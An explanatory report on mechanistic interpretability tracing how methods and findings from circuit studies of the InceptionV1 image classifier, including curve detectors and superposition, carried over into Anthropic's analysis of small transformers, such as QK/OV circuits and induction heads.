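# From small-model to frontier-model interpretability: what carried over in people, tools, methods and findings

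## What can pass from research on small models to research on large ones

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations its internal parts perform. In 2018 Chris Olah began studying the internals of an image classifier, InceptionV1, to work out how it recognised curves, dogs and cars. This grew into a research programme at OpenAI, and Olah, Cammarata and colleagues set out its claims and methods in *Zoom In* (2020). At the end of 2021 a team at the AI company Anthropic, which Olah had joined, published the first results of a similar project on language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed very small models that the team had built for study.

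From 2023 onwards, researchers applied methods related to those used on small models to production models, the language models that companies deploy to users, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. Some of the same people did both kinds of work, and the later papers use much of the vocabulary of the small-model research. It is harder to say how much the later work owes to the earlier, and the answer depends on what the small-model research had produced that others could use.

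### Networks, features and circuits

A neural network calculates in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those the previous layer produced. A neuron is one unit in a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for a given input. To get that number, the neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. In InceptionV1, the function replaces negative sums with zero, so a neuron excites another through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one. Training adjusts millions of weights until the network's outputs are good. Nobody chooses the weights by hand, so anyone who wants to know what they do has to reverse-engineer them.

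Modern language models use a design called the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as a learned vector that stands for the token, and each layer reads from it and adds something back. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out a rescaling step,

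$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention output has gone in. The final vector is thus the starting vector plus everything that any layer has written, and from it the model computes a score for every possible next token. Because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much one component contributed to the prediction directly.

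The two added terms have different functions. Attention heads move information between token positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work separates into two parts: the QK circuit determines which token the head attends to, and the OV circuit determines what it copies from that token. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain ordinary neurons and process each position separately. They often transform information or retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026).

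A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a floppy ear. Many neurons in InceptionV1 seem to stand for a single feature, but Olah and colleagues also describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Researchers therefore usually model a feature as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons in a layer. The simplest case is a single neuron.

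Researchers have not settled on a definition beyond that. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as units that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, whether or not a human could name them. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept that people can interpret, and also require it to have a causal effect on what the model does. Something that counts as a feature in one paper may not count in another, which makes it harder to compare findings across years.

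A circuit is a set of features or components, with the connections between them, that together perform an identifiable computation. For example, one car-detecting neuron in InceptionV1 takes input from wheel features at the bottom of its field of view and window features at the top. Those features and the weights connecting them to the neuron make up a small circuit. In work on transformers, the word has come to mean two rather different things. Some researchers look for the smallest set of attention heads or layers that can reproduce a behaviour across a dataset of prompts. Others trace how features affect one another on a single prompt, as in an attribution graph.

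### How far apart the models are

InceptionV1 is small by present standards and was fairly small in its own day. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) lists 22 layers with weights, and its layer-by-layer counts add up to about 6.8 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018) rounds this to 7 million and gives 60 million for AlexNet, which had won the same image-recognition contest two years earlier. Distill, the online journal that published the work on InceptionV1, gave a count of around 10,000 neurons, which in its view a group could study one at a time.

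Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers, made up only of attention heads. They left out MLP layers partly because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of the work. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has both attention heads and MLP layers. According to *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026), it has 12 layers with 12 heads each, a residual stream 768 numbers wide and 124 million parameters. An MLP layer typically has four neurons for every dimension of the residual stream, so GPT-2 small has nearly 37,000 MLP neurons.

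Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions. With 96 layers, only 10,000 dimensions and the usual four MLP neurons per dimension in each layer, a model would have nearly 4 million MLP neurons, or almost 400 for every neuron in InceptionV1. Depth adds a separate difficulty, because halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all of those neurons have to pass information to later layers through it.

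Small and large models also differ in more than size. InceptionV1 handles images and has no attention heads or residual stream, and the Anthropic team found that it had to approach transformers quite differently. Recent language models also differ from the textbook transformer. Some share parts of the attention calculation between heads, and some send each token through only a few of many alternative MLPs. If a result from InceptionV1 doesn't appear in a production model, scale is one of several possible reasons.

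### People, software, habits and findings

At least four things can carry over from small-model research, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

People are the easiest to trace, because papers list their authors. Of the nine people whom Distill credits with its series on InceptionV1, only Olah also co-wrote Anthropic's 2021 paper. The acknowledgements suggest closer contact between the groups. *Zoom In* thanks Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish and Amanda Askell, who all later co-wrote the Anthropic paper, and that paper thanks three members of the earlier group. But a name on two papers shows only that the person was involved in both. Statements of who did what are more informative, up to a point. In the Anthropic paper, Elhage and colleagues credit Olah with the foundational ideas of their framework and Neel Nanda with improving the team's understanding of how heads combine, but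 add that nobody could disentangle all the contributions.

Software can be traced from small-model to large-model research when a later program imports an earlier one, copies part of it, or names it in the documentation as the program it replaces. Elhage wrote a library called Garcon that gives researchers access to the activations and weights of a model of any size, so in principle the same tool could be used on a two-layer transformer and a production model. Reusing code can also carry over errors. A bug in another of the team's libraries made one diagram in the 2021 paper show the heads of a two-layer model as less interconnected than they were. Tracing code will miss cases where someone used an old tool for years and then wrote a new one from scratch.

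Working habits are ways of doing research that do not depend on a particular model or program. Olah and colleagues, for instance, used seven kinds of evidence to argue that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including the photographs that activated a neuron most and a hand-built version of the circuit that behaved much like the original. Evidence that a habit has passed on would appear in the methods section of a later paper. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe reverse engineering as breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal, and they note that one would treat an engine the same way. Because these steps are so general, finding them in a paper on a production model is only weak evidence that its methods came from the InceptionV1 work, and finding the same unusual check,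 with a citation, is much better evidence.

A finding is a claim about what networks contain or how they compute, and the evidence that it has carried over is a replication in a larger model. A replication can succeed only in part. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", where the natural next word is "Anna". Only a few of these heads acted directly on the output, and they attended to the two names. A preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, again found that only a few heads acted directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the names.

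That difference may not be due to size, because models of the same size differ too. *Same behavior, different mechanism* compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same design that a Stanford project had trained from different random starting points. The experimenters swapped the activations of attention heads between inputs and looked for the smallest set of heads sufficient for the same task. At a strict threshold, they found a set of four heads for GPT-2 small, from a search over 14 candidates, and sets of two or three for the Stanford models. So a failed replication in a larger model is hard to interpret without knowing how much small models vary among themselves.

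### Three grades of finding

When people say a finding "carried over", they may mean that someone checked it in a large model, or only that people kept believing it. This report uses three grades to distinguish these cases.

A finding is *confirmed in large models* if someone has found it in a production model, or one of comparable size, using a test that it could have failed. If only part of the finding matches, only that part is confirmed.

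A finding is *kept as an assumption* if later researchers built it into a tool and rely on the tool without having established the finding independently. Barez and colleagues write that the field's core hypotheses lack rigorous proof but have still shaped the choice of methods. Superposition is the obvious candidate. It is the rationale for the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Finding that these directions are interpretable is not enough to confirm superposition because, according to the survey, such methods can recover interpretable features even where there is none.

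A finding is *dropped* if later evidence contradicted it or if researchers stopped relying on it. A dropped finding may still be true but too laborious to use. Olah and colleagues allowed from the start that some of their main claims might be dropped. They called the claims speculative and compared them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which survive in modern biology while the third was badly wrong.

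Each grade applies to a claim as worded, and the wording often matters a lot. "Features are directions" may mean that some features are directions or that all of them are. Evidence from a large model could confirm the first claim and refute the second.

### The counterfactual difficulty

Suppose that in 2025 a team skillfully traces a computation through a production model. Its members may have learned to do this on small models or in another field, or their employer may have hired people able enough to learn it quickly whatever their background. The published paper could look much the same in each case.

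Small-model research borrowed heavily from other fields, so an idea that also appears in large-model research could plausibly have come from one of those fields instead. Olah and colleagues say that three of their seven tests for curve detectors are classic methods from visual neuroscience. Sharkey and colleagues connect the study of single neurons with the "neuron doctrine", the idea that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system. Sparse autoencoders build on sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field were working on in the 1990s, and *Zoom In* thanks Olshausen. Elhage and colleagues say that most of the mathematical observations in their framework were not new and that their contribution was to use them for reverse engineering. Perhaps these ideas would have reached researchers on large models even without the small-model work, and more directly.

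Lessons also passed from large models to small ones. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) uses tiny models as its examples, but it reports that experiments on large models informed it, and it describes Garcon as a tool for large models especially. It also credits most of Anthropic's technical staff with helping to build the infrastructure for training models. The team's advantages in computing power and colleagues are difficult to separate from anything its members learned on two-layer transformers.

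Nobody can rerun the years from 2018 to 2022 without the small models, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. If newcomers who never worked on small models do equally good work on production models, that weakens the case that skills carried over. The case is stronger if a technique used on production models depends on a detail that researchers first worked out on small ones and that was not already known in neuroscience or statistics.

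## Reading circuits in an image classifier, 2018–2021

Chris Olah began studying InceptionV1 at Google Brain by trying to visualise what the network's neurons respond to. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in their announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, trace the work back to 2015, when early attempts to visualise how networks process images produced psychedelic pictures. Google released the code as DeepDream, which became popular with artists, while some of the researchers kept studying how the networks work. In 2018, Olah tried to explain neurons through their weights, and he continued this work at OpenAI. His group there, the Clarity team, opened the "Circuits" series in Distill in March 2020 with *Zoom In*.

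### Feature visualisation

Most of this work relied on feature visualisation, a technique that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert demonstrated on the same network in *Feature Visualization* (2017). It adjusts the image while keeping the network's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training.

A researcher picks a neuron and starts from an image of random noise. A program runs the image through the network, records the neuron's activation, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase that activation. The program then changes every pixel a little in that direction and repeats the process. One example in the 2017 article runs for 2,048 steps.

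Without further constraints, this tends to produce fine, high-frequency patterns that mean nothing to a person. Neurons in trained networks often respond very strongly to such patterns for reasons that are unclear, according to Explainable Intelligent Systems' *Feature Visualization*, and researchers have put much of their effort into getting rid of them. The remedy is regularisation, which restricts the images that the search can end up with. In its simplest form the program looks for

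$$x^* = \arg\max_x \,\big[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,\big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the neuron's activation on image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty, for instance on large differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Another common remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step. A pattern that works only when every pixel is in exactly the right place then no longer raises the activation reliably.

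Some of what a viewer sees in a feature visualisation comes from the researcher's choice of regulariser. The risk of being misled is greatest when the regulariser is a second network trained to generate realistic images, because that network can add plausible details to which the neuron doesn't respond. Olah's group didn't use such a network when checking what neurons detect. A feature visualisation also shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, which may be a poor guide to its usual behaviour. Researchers can even build a network whose feature visualisations show arbitrary patterns unrelated to how it processes natural images.

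### From one photograph to the weights

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined feature visualisation with other techniques in interactive diagrams. They used InceptionV1, which they called GoogLeNet, because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. That was a sensible way to start, but it means that most of the later claims about understandable neurons came from a network that was not chosen at random.

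The team's main example is a photograph of a Labrador retriever. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons at every position in the image. At each position, a layer therefore produces a list of activations, one per neuron, and the raw list is meaningless to a reader. The team replaced each number with its neuron's feature visualisation, so the position of the dog's ear shows pictures of floppy ears. They called this a semantic dictionary. They preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. For example, the network has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different droopiness and length.

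To find out which neurons mattered for the answer "Labrador retriever", they used attribution, which estimates how much each neuron contributed to an output. Their version multiplies the neuron's activation $a_i$ by the rate at which the output score $y$ rises with it:

$$\text{contribution of } i \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}.$$

A layer has tens of thousands of activations, too many to show, so they also used matrix factorisation, a statistical method, to sort activations that tend to occur together into a handful of groups. The groups are specific to each photograph.

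The team had doubts about attribution. The formula treats the output as a linear function of the activations, and over many layers this can be badly wrong. They trusted it more between adjacent layers, where the relationship is close to linear. Before the step that sets negative sums to zero, the value of neuron $j$ is

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i,$$

where $b_j$ is a constant, so the earlier neuron $i$ contributes exactly $w_{ij}a_i$. The activation $a_i$ varies from photograph to photograph, but the weight $w_{ij}$ does not. If a researcher knows what both neurons detect, the weight between them says something about the network in general, and the work on circuits was largely an attempt to exploit this.

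### The three claims

Olah and colleagues organised that work around three claims. The first is that features are "the fundamental unit of neural networks", that they correspond to directions, and that people can rigorously study and understand them. The second is that weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also rigorously study and understand. The third, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

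"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) presented its claims partly as descriptions of networks and partly as advice on how to study them. It noted that other researchers had already suggested versions of the claims about features and universality. The claim about features relied on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons. The paper acknowledged that many researchers were unconvinced. Some thought that image classifiers rely mainly on texture, and others that an apparent "ear detector" could be responding to something that tends to appear alongside ears.

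They had less evidence for universality, and they called it anecdotal. They had seen two families of low-level neurons, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, in InceptionV1 and three other image classifiers. They had also seen a couple of low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, InceptionV1's training set. If universality turned out to be mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to focus on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. They thought circuits research could survive this, but not the failure of either of the other claims.

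Nobody had predicted high-low frequency detectors, whereas finding curve detectors in InceptionV1 was no great surprise because neuroscientists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes neurons that respond when one side of their patch of the image has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They make sense in hindsight, since this often happens at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. But because they were unexpected, a team that saw only what it expected would probably not have reported them.

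### Evidence that the neurons detect curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) chose curves as a test case because curves are only a modest step from edges, which most researchers agreed networks detect. They focused on ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer. Each neuron responds to curves at a particular angle with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together the ten cover nearly all orientations. Other neurons, which respond to curves at two orientations, help fill the gaps.

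Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewarded variety among the images. If a neuron had responded about equally to curves and to something else, some of these images should have shown the other thing. But the test couldn't rule out weak responses to other things, so the team then looked at photographs.

"Curve Detectors" concentrated on one neuron, which fires in 11% of cases across the dataset, mostly weakly. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations, sorting them into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Images that made the neuron fire strongly reliably contained a curve. But strong firing is so rare that, when the labels were extrapolated to the whole dataset, the neuron fired weakly or not at all on most of the images counted as curves.

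The team weighted each activation level by its size as well as its frequency, as a rough measure of how much it affects later layers. On that measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity. The team blamed the rest on labelling errors and noisy images. Some evidence supported this, as attribution picked out faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and he had started seeing afterimages of curves after looking at so many. Still, 55% is not very high, and it comes from one person's labels for one neuron. The case for discounting the other 45% also depends on attribution being right about curves that Cammarata couldn't see.

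Drawings gave cleaner results because the team could vary one property at a time. The best drawn curves raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, which grew as the team rounded them off. When the team rotated photographs that made one curve detector fire, its activation gradually fell and its neighbour's rose, as one would expect if the ten neurons are rotated versions of the same detector.

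The drawings also showed that changes in orientation or curvature too small to notice could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, and Cammarata and colleagues described the detectors as fragile. So there is good evidence that these neurons detect curves in ordinary images, but much weaker evidence that they would still do so if someone were trying to fool them.

### How the weights produce a curve detector

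The curve detectors in mixed3b get much of their input from simpler curve detectors in the layer before. Each connection between an early detector and a later one is a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each position in a small patch. When both detectors respond to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The later neuron fires when early detectors detect short pieces of curve along the same arc. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along that arc, so they suppress the later neuron.

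Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, showed that this pattern rotates along with the detectors. They call this symmetry equivariance. It saves a lot of work, because anyone who understands one curve detector understands most of how the others work. Their diagram simplifies the full circuit. It shows only four of the ten detectors, which they say they picked for their clean weights and even spacing. Each 5×5 grid combines two successive steps of the network and leaves out the function between them that turns negative values to zero. The circuit also has a long tail of smaller weights whose purpose the team didn't know.

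The same article describes a test of whether the families in InceptionV1 were rotated copies of single features. The team trained a new classifier in which half the neurons came in 16 rotated copies by design, and predicted that it would learn similar features. It learned curve detectors and counterparts of several other families, although it classified images very badly because nobody had tuned it. The design guaranteed the rotated copies, so only the features it learned count as evidence.

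The most demanding test was to build the circuit by hand. Olah made the first artificial version, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). A small Python program set the weights of an empty network according to the team's account of how edges combine into lines, and lines into curves. The reconstruction has hundreds of neurons over five layers, according to Olah's conference slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020). The circuit has around 50,000 parameters.

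The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves over a range of radii and orientations approximately as the originals did, but were less tolerant of different colours and textures. The result is good evidence that the team's explanation includes every step needed to detect a plainly drawn curve, since a missing step would have left the artificial neurons unable to do it. It is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses those steps and no others, because the same job can often be done in slightly different ways.

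Editing the original network tests an explanation more directly. InceptionV1 has a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers, with separate pathways for heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons respond to heads facing either way. Olah reports that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right, as the team's reading of the circuit predicts.

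### Working habits

The team also learned research methods, such as studying a single neuron or family of neurons for a very long time. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them, and they came to think that a complete account would take a book. They did not recommend this much study for every neuron, since they had grasped the basics of curve detectors at first glance. They spent most of the extra months checking that first impression, and some of the techniques they developed were useful for other neurons.

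The researchers also checked each claim by several methods with different weaknesses. Feature visualisation can miss weak responses, photographs can mislead because curves tend to appear alongside other things, and drawings may be unlike anything in the training data. A mistaken explanation could fairly easily pass one of these checks, but it would probably fail another. The checks were only partly independent, because the same few people chose the neurons, ran the tests and judged the results.

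A third habit was reading weights directly. Olah compared a network to a program in which every variable has lost its definition. Nobody can follow such a program without first working out what the variables stand for, so the team studied neurons before connections and used feature visualisations as variable names. Olah gives the example of neuron 4b:409, whose picture of a dog's head is easier to remember and more informative than its number. Naming neurons this way requires a network that handles images, but researchers can read the weights between two units of known meaning in other networks too.

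Finally, they built interactive interfaces, both to find results and to explain them. Many of the visualisations were made with the software library Lucid. On the OpenAI Microscope website, anyone could look up a neuron and within seconds see its feature visualisation and the photographs that activated it most strongly. Interfaces like this let people look quickly through thousands of neurons, but they also make it easier to cherry-pick the ones that look good. The 2018 article had already warned that people might one day train models to look right in an interface without being right.

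### Polysemantic neurons and the cost of the work

The team knew about polysemantic neurons from the start, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* already mentions them. They are a much bigger problem for reading weights than for describing single neurons. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that a researcher can't consider separately.

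One circuit suggested that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, were not an accident. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars from their wheels and windows, but the next layer has no corresponding car detector. Instead, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The team called this superposition. They hoped that someone could either "unfold" a network into one with pure features or train networks in which polysemantic neurons didn't form.

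Progress in understanding InceptionV1 was uneven in 2020. In a talk that year, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Nearly all the neurons they did not understand must therefore have been in the middle and later layers, which hold more abstract features and contribute most directly to the final answer. He said that nobody fully understood any non-trivial network, and he suspected that some features might remain unseen because each was a small part of many neurons. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1 and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features.

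The research also needed patient people with an eye for visualisations, and there were few of them. The project's online channel had more than 300 members in 2020, but only about 20 were active and about ten were researchers working on circuits. Months of work had gone into ten neurons in an early layer of a fairly small network. Olah listed very large models as an open problem and suggested either grouping circuits into larger units that researchers could understand as wholes, or studying only the differences between a new network and one they already understood.

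## The move to small transformers, 2021–2022

At Anthropic, Olah and his new colleagues began with the simplest transformers they could train. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find patterns in them that would recur in larger models, and then to study progressively larger ones.

### What the vision work could supply

The team kept several habits from the work on InceptionV1. It still assumed that a weight means little until one knows what it connects. It still relied on interactive diagrams, for which Olah wrote the PySvelte library, and on an internal website, built on Garcon, where team members could edit text and watch the activations change. It also invited outside researchers to comment on its papers and replicate the results, an idea it credits to Distill.

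Feature visualisation was harder to reuse because it works by slightly changing every pixel of an image. Text has no direct equivalent, since each token comes from a fixed list, with no token halfway between "cat" and "car".

Elhage and colleagues also made little progress with the neurons in MLP layers, and struggled even to form hypotheses about what most of them did. The exceptions were neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In theory, MLP neurons should be fairly readable, since each one passes through its own activation function and they outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream. The team could put this problem off by training transformers without MLP layers.

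Attention was also new. In InceptionV1 the grid of weights between two neurons is the same for every image, whereas in a transformer, how strongly one position affects another depends on the text. Elhage and colleagues describe attention as a generalisation of the vision network's grids, with heads in place of relative positions. A head that always attends to the previous token works like one cell of a grid, but a head that attends to the most recent verb matches no single cell, because the verb's distance from the current token varies.

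### The residual stream as a shared channel

The layers of a transformer communicate only through the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues treated as a channel that does no processing of its own. In their small models the stream typically had 768 dimensions and each attention head could read or write only 64, so two heads can use separate parts of the stream and hardly affect each other. Anything a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, and the team saw hints that some heads and neurons do this.

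Since the stream is a sum, it is possible to work out how strongly any layer is connected to any later one. Suppose an early layer has activations $a$ and writes $W_O^{1}a$ to the stream, where $W_O^{1}$ is its matrix of output weights. A later layer reads the stream by multiplying it by its own input weights, $W_I^{2}$. If $x$ is everything else in the stream, the later layer receives

$$W_I^{2}\,(x + W_O^{1}a) = W_I^{2}x + (W_I^{2}W_O^{1})\,a.$$

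The product $W_I^{2}W_O^{1}$ is a matrix of virtual weights. Training never sets these weights directly, but they do the same job as the weights between neighbouring layers in InceptionV1, even when many other layers lie in between. (Elhage and colleagues leave out the rescaling before each layer, most of which can be folded into the weights.)

Virtual weights were especially useful because the individual numbers in the residual stream need not mean anything. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behavior unchanged. In InceptionV1, by contrast, the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The vision team's method of examining units one by one was therefore not a sensible way to study the stream.

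### The two circuits in an attention head

Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at token position $i$. (From here on, $h$ stands for a head.) Apart from a constant scaling, the output of one head at position $i$ is

$$\mathrm{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\big(x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j\big).$$

$W_V$ reduces $x_j$ to a short vector of, say, 64 numbers, and $W_O$ expands the result back to the width of the stream. $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that the head at position $i$ gives to position $j$. To calculate it, the head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query vector and $x_j$ by $W_K$ to get a key vector. It then multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores for all values of $j$ into positive shares that add up to one. The sum stops at $j=i$ because the model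 can't use later tokens.

The four matrices act only in pairs, so Elhage and colleagues replaced them with two, $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$. These define the QK and OV circuits, which researchers can study separately.

The attention shares are the only nonlinear part of the head's formula. Saving all the shares from one run of an attention-only model and holding them fixed on a second run makes the model's output a linear function of its input tokens. This makes the second half of the problem much easier, but it doesn't explain why the head attended where it did. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) freezes attention in the same way to build attribution graphs, and cites the 2021 paper for the method.

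### A transformer as a sum of paths

The simplest transformer has no layers. Let $t_i$ be a vector with one entry for each token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token at position $i$ is 1 and the rest are 0. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns $t_i$ into a residual-stream vector, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns that vector into a score for every possible next token. The result, $W_UW_E\,t_i$, depends only on the current token, so the model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

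Adding one layer of attention heads and multiplying out the brackets gives the scores $T_i$ at position $i$ as

$$T_i = W_UW_E\,t_i+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}A^h_{ij}\;W_UW^h_{OV}W_E\,t_j .$$

Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first path skips the heads, and each of the others goes through one head. The matrix $W_UW^h_{OV}W_E$ has a row and a column for every token, so a researcher can look up how much attending to one token raises the score of another. Similarly, $W_E^{\top}W^h_{QK}W_E$ lists how strongly each token attends to every other, ignoring position. Both matrices connect tokens, which people can already read, unlike the neurons that the weights in InceptionV1 connect.

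A one-layer model therefore works with patterns of three tokens: an earlier one, the current one, and a possible next one. Take "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". If a head makes both "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay", the model gets both phrases right. But the earlier token alone determines which scores the head raises, so it must also raise the scores of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found mistakes like this in the weights, which illustrates how reading weights can explain a model's errors. However, they chose some of the examples because they were interesting, and did not measure how much such errors worsened the model's predictions.

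With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each of these matrices has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said they understood a one-layer model the way one might understand a giant linear regression. They could follow every step of the calculation, but the whole was far too large for anyone to hold in mind.

They therefore looked for ways to summarise a matrix, especially to find heads that copy, meaning that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next. Their test used the eigenvalues of $W_UW^h_{OV}W_E$, because an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue is a combination of tokens that raises its own scores. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mainly copied, which matched what they saw when they inspected the weights. They warned that the test isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower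 the scores of some tokens when the head attends to them.

With a second layer, heads can also work in sequence. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. The team held the attention shares fixed and removed every path through two heads. This made little difference to the predictions, so most of what the second layer added had to come from another source. First-layer heads can also change where second-layer heads attend, which is how the model builds an induction head.

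### How an induction head predicts a repeated token

If the text so far is A B C A, where each letter is a token, an induction head predicts B, because B followed A earlier. It relies on a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends to the token just before each position and copies information about it there.

| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | What the induction head's key represents |
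|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "the token before was A" | A |
| 3 | C | "the token before was B" | B |
| 4 | A | "the token before was C" | C |

At position 4, the induction head's query represents the current token, A. The query best matches the key at position 2, so the head attends there. The head's OV circuit copies the token at that position, B, which raises the score of B as the next token.

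In terms of weights, the induction head $h_2$ reads what the previous-token head $h_1$ wrote at position $j$. If $h_1$ attends only to the previous token, the score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ includes the term

$$t_i^{\top}\,W_E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\,W_E\,t_{j-1},$$

which compares the current token $t_i$ with the token before position $j$. If the product of the matrices between them gives high scores to identical tokens, the head will attend to whatever followed the current token last time. A one-layer model can't do this because its attention scores depend only on the two tokens at $i$ and $j$.

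Elhage and colleagues tested this account with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The rule should work for any tokens, but knowing which words usually go together wouldn't help with random ones. The induction heads attended where the rule predicted. The test resembles using drawings to test curve detectors.

The team also checked the weights and found that the induction heads' OV matrices and the matching term above both had almost entirely positive eigenvalues, as copying and matching require. The explanation could have failed this test. The team had picked these heads because they read heavily from the previous-token head, but a strong connection between two heads could just as well have had negative eigenvalues.

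The explanation was incomplete even for two-layer models. When Olah later corrected the bug in the team's diagram of connections between heads, the new diagram showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to several recent tokens. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained its own two-layer models and replaced each head's attention with an idealised version. Adam Scherlis of Redwood reported the results in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). Perfect attention to the previous token recovered 99% of what the model lost when the researchers removed the first head. The simple rule in the table for the induction head recovered only about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10%.

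### The phase change

Language models usually predict tokens late in a text better than early ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning, although many people use the term more narrowly for learning a task from examples in a prompt. They measured it as the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size.

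To test this in larger models, Olsson and colleagues needed a more precise definition of an induction head. The 2021 paper had used the name loosely, for heads that tended to share certain behaviours and mechanisms. Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers, they based the new definition only on behaviour. Given a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head has to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's score. This definition works for a model of any size, but a head can meet it without using the mechanism in the table. They saw signs that GPT-2 also has a different mechanism, in which an earlier head copies the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

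They studied 34 transformers. Most were small, with one to six layers, and came in versions with and without MLP layers. Six were "full-scale" models of 13 million to 13 billion parameters, which Anthropic also used in other projects. The team saved 200 copies of each small model throughout training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale one.

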